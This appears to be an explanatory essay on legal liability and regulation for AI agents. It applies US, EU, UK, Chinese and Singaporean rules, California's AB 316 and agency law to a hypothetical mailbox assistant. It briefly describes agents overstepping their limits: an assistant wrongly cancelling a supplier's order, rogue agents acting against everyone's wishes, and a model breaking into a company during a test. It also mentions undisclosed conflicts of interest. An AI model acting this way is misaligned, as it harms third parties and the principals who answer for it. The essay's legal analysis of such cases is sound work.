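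In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It covers security, how agents from different companies can work together, and how to establish an agent's identity and whom it acts for. These standards will be voluntary, but courts often treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports more cautious advice from six cybersecurity agencies, including those of the US and the UK. The agencies recommend using agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not giving them unrestricted access to sensitive data.

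Congress may go further. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants autonomous agents to behave like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put someone else's interests before their own.

The table shows how the descriptions apply to the mailbox assistant. Borderline cases could be decided either way, because none of the authorities wrote its text with this example in mind.

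| Text | First version that clearly fits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions: "agent" | C | Policy |
| EU AI Act: "AI system" | A | Binding, in stages |
| European Commission's guidance: "agent" | B, through its function calls | Explains the Act; no separate duties |
| DRCF paper: "agent" | C | None; existing law binds |
| Singapore's framework: "agent" | C | Voluntary |

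Three of the four descriptions of an "agent" put the line between B and C, where the assistant's actions begin to affect other people. None of the four requires the system to start work by itself, so D, which writes emails without being asked for each one, is in the same class as C, which follows one instruction.

### "The AI did it" is no defence

Definitions matter less once something has gone wrong and a court has to decide who pays. Some companies have tried to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger who had relied on an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

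A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out a similar argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Suppose D wrongly cancels a Californian supplier's order and the supplier sues. Neither the office nor the model's developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody told D to cancel it.

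The law removes one defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The supplier still has to prove everything an ordinary claim requires, such as a broken contract or a lack of care. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the loss, blame someone else's negligence, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

The last of these may let the banned defence return in another form, because "the model did it by itself" and "nobody could have predicted that the model would do it" rest on much the same facts. But the second argument also depends on evidence about whether that type of accident was predictable. An office that knew agents sometimes go beyond their instructions will find it hard to call such an action unforeseeable, even if the particular email surprised everyone, and this will get harder as more incidents are published.

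To decide whether someone took reasonable care, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose that D sends 100 cancellations a year, that one in 200 is a mistake, and that each mistake costs a supplier £20,000:

expected harm per year = 100 × (1/200) × £20,000 = £10,000

A clerk who takes three minutes to check each cancellation needs five hours a year, which costs £150 at £30 an hour. Even if the clerk catches only half the mistakes, the checks prevent £5,000 of harm, so an office that skips them looks careless. Checking every email D sends might cost more than it saves, in which case this test would not require it. The test fits agents well because it depends on the possible harm and the cost of preventing it, and D's degree of agency matters only if it affects one of those.

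### Is an AI agent like an employee?

The law has detailed rules about human agents, such as estate agents and purchasing clerks. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai compare these rules with the way engineers think about software. A human agent acts for another person, called the principal. The agent has the authority that the principal states outright, plus implied authority to do what the job reasonably requires. If the office tells a clerk to arrange a meeting with two suppliers, the clerk may book a modest room but not a ballroom. Riedl and Desai see the same difficulty in AI alignment, since no instruction spells out everything the user wants.

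They find that computer scientists have paid less attention to loyalty and to the people on the other side of a deal. A human buyer must not take a secret commission from a seller. An AI agent could have a built-in conflict of interest if, for instance, a hamper company paid E's supplier for every order. The DRCF paper also warns that undisclosed partnerships could shape what agents do. Senator Warner's fiduciary duty targets this kind of conflict, and it would be useful even if the agent never made a mistake.

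Under agency law's doctrine of apparent authority, a firm that leads outsiders to believe someone may act for it has to stand by what that person does. If the office gives D its email address and signature, a supplier can reasonably assume that D's cancellations come from the office. On this reasoning, the cancellation would bind the office even if the prompt had forbidden D to cancel anything, because the supplier could not see the prompt.

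American courts do not treat software as an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The distinction affects liability. A human agent who exceeds their authority can personally owe the other side compensation, but D has no money. Employers can also escape liability when an employee causes harm while pursuing something unrelated to the job. If an office could use the same excuse for its AI assistant, the people harmed would have a weaker claim the more erratically the assistant behaved. California's AB 316 appears to rule out this excuse, which amounts to a claim that the AI acted on its own.

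Agency law therefore seems more useful as a source of duties than of excuses. Courts can borrow apparent authority and loyalty from it without treating D as an employee.

### The company that made the model

The office chose the prompt, the permissions and the timer, so it is the natural first target of a lawsuit. The company that trained the model is harder to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The developer has no contract with the supplier whose order D cancelled, and it can point out that the office or another firm built the harness and decided to let D send cancellations. American courts also generally do not let people recover a purely financial loss, such as a lost order, from a careless stranger.

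The gap matters because some precautions are worthwhile only for the developer. Suppose that 10,000 offices use the same model and each causes £10,000 of expected harm a year, or £100 million in total. New training that cost £5 million and halved the mistakes would prevent £50 million of harm. No single office could justify paying for it, and none has access to the model's training. If victims can sue only the offices, only customer complaints give the developer a reason to spend the money.

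There are also arguments against making developers pay for everything. A developer cannot see most of the ways customers use its model, and an office that knew someone else would always pay might give D far too many permissions. In sessions with the DRCF, which published its conclusions in April (DRCF, 2026), firms asked for tiers of responsibility and a clear "issuer of record" for each agent. They also suggested "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, so that a supplier could find out who is behind D before acting on its email.

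These gaps are especially important in the United States because the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Experts doubt that current law covers agents that act against everyone's wishes, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not cover as much. The main federal hacking statute punishes a person who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorization, but when a model broke into a real company during a test, its developer had intended only an exercise.

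In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI company's fault had harmed them, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation. A separate directive on defective products covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims need not prove that the maker was careless. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a person injured by a faulty care robot, but not the supplier with the cancelled order.

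### Should agents have a legal category of their own?

Some calls for a separate legal category for AI systems go as far as legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. Legal personhood is useful for companies because they own assets that a court can seize. An AI system with no assets could not pay damages, and its owner could use it to avoid liability. An August 2026 essay on AIhub argues that even the language of personhood has this effect, because people who mistake a system's functional independence for moral agency stop holding the responsible humans to account. Requiring each system to carry insurance would weaken the objection, but then the insurer would be paying, and the legislature could require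 the owner to buy the policy without making the system a legal person.

The more modest proposal is to define "AI agent" in law and assign duties to the people who make and use one. Firms told the DRCF that they did not want a "blunt, binary label". They prefer regulators to set duties according to what a system does, how much autonomy it has, and the risk in each setting. The firms have an interest in this approach, since a label would impose obligations at once, whereas they could dispute duties that depend on context. Small firms might not benefit, because they would need lawyers to dispute them.

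Even so, the firms have good reason to object to a label. Version B fits some of the descriptions in the table but not others, and a company near the line could redesign its product to fall on the side that suits it. A label would also cover agents that check computers overnight and do almost no harm, but miss a credit-scoring system that takes no action of its own and can still ruin someone's chance of a loan. China's Opinions define agents but still have to sort them by setting and potential impact before assigning any duties.

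Regulating by outcome has its own weakness, because a duty that starts only after harm occurs comes too late for basic precautions. If D cancels an order and the office has kept no log, nobody can reconstruct why. A way to stop the agent and a named company that must answer for it also need to be in place beforehand. Firms told the DRCF that agents already act faster than their governance processes can review. For these precautions, a clear trigger set in advance is better than leaving each company to judge the risk for itself.

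A legislature could regulate software by what it does rather than by whether it counts as an "agent". For example, it could require a log, a way to stop the system and a responsible company for any software that sends messages or commits money outside the organization without a person's approval. This rule would cover C, D and E but not A or B. It could also cover the script that pays refunds overnight, which the AI Act misses. Heavier duties could then depend on the setting, as both China and the EU intend.

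Such a rule would probably catch too much at first, including automatic receipts and out-of-office replies, so its authors would have to add exceptions. People could also get around it with an approval button that nobody takes seriously. One of the firms' ideas, "intent expiry", could help with agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. It ends an agent's authority when its task ends, so an agent that is looking for a mortgage must stop once its user has one. Version C's authority would end with the meeting. E's goal of keeping clients happy never ends, so someone in the office would have to decide at fixed intervals whether to renew its permission.
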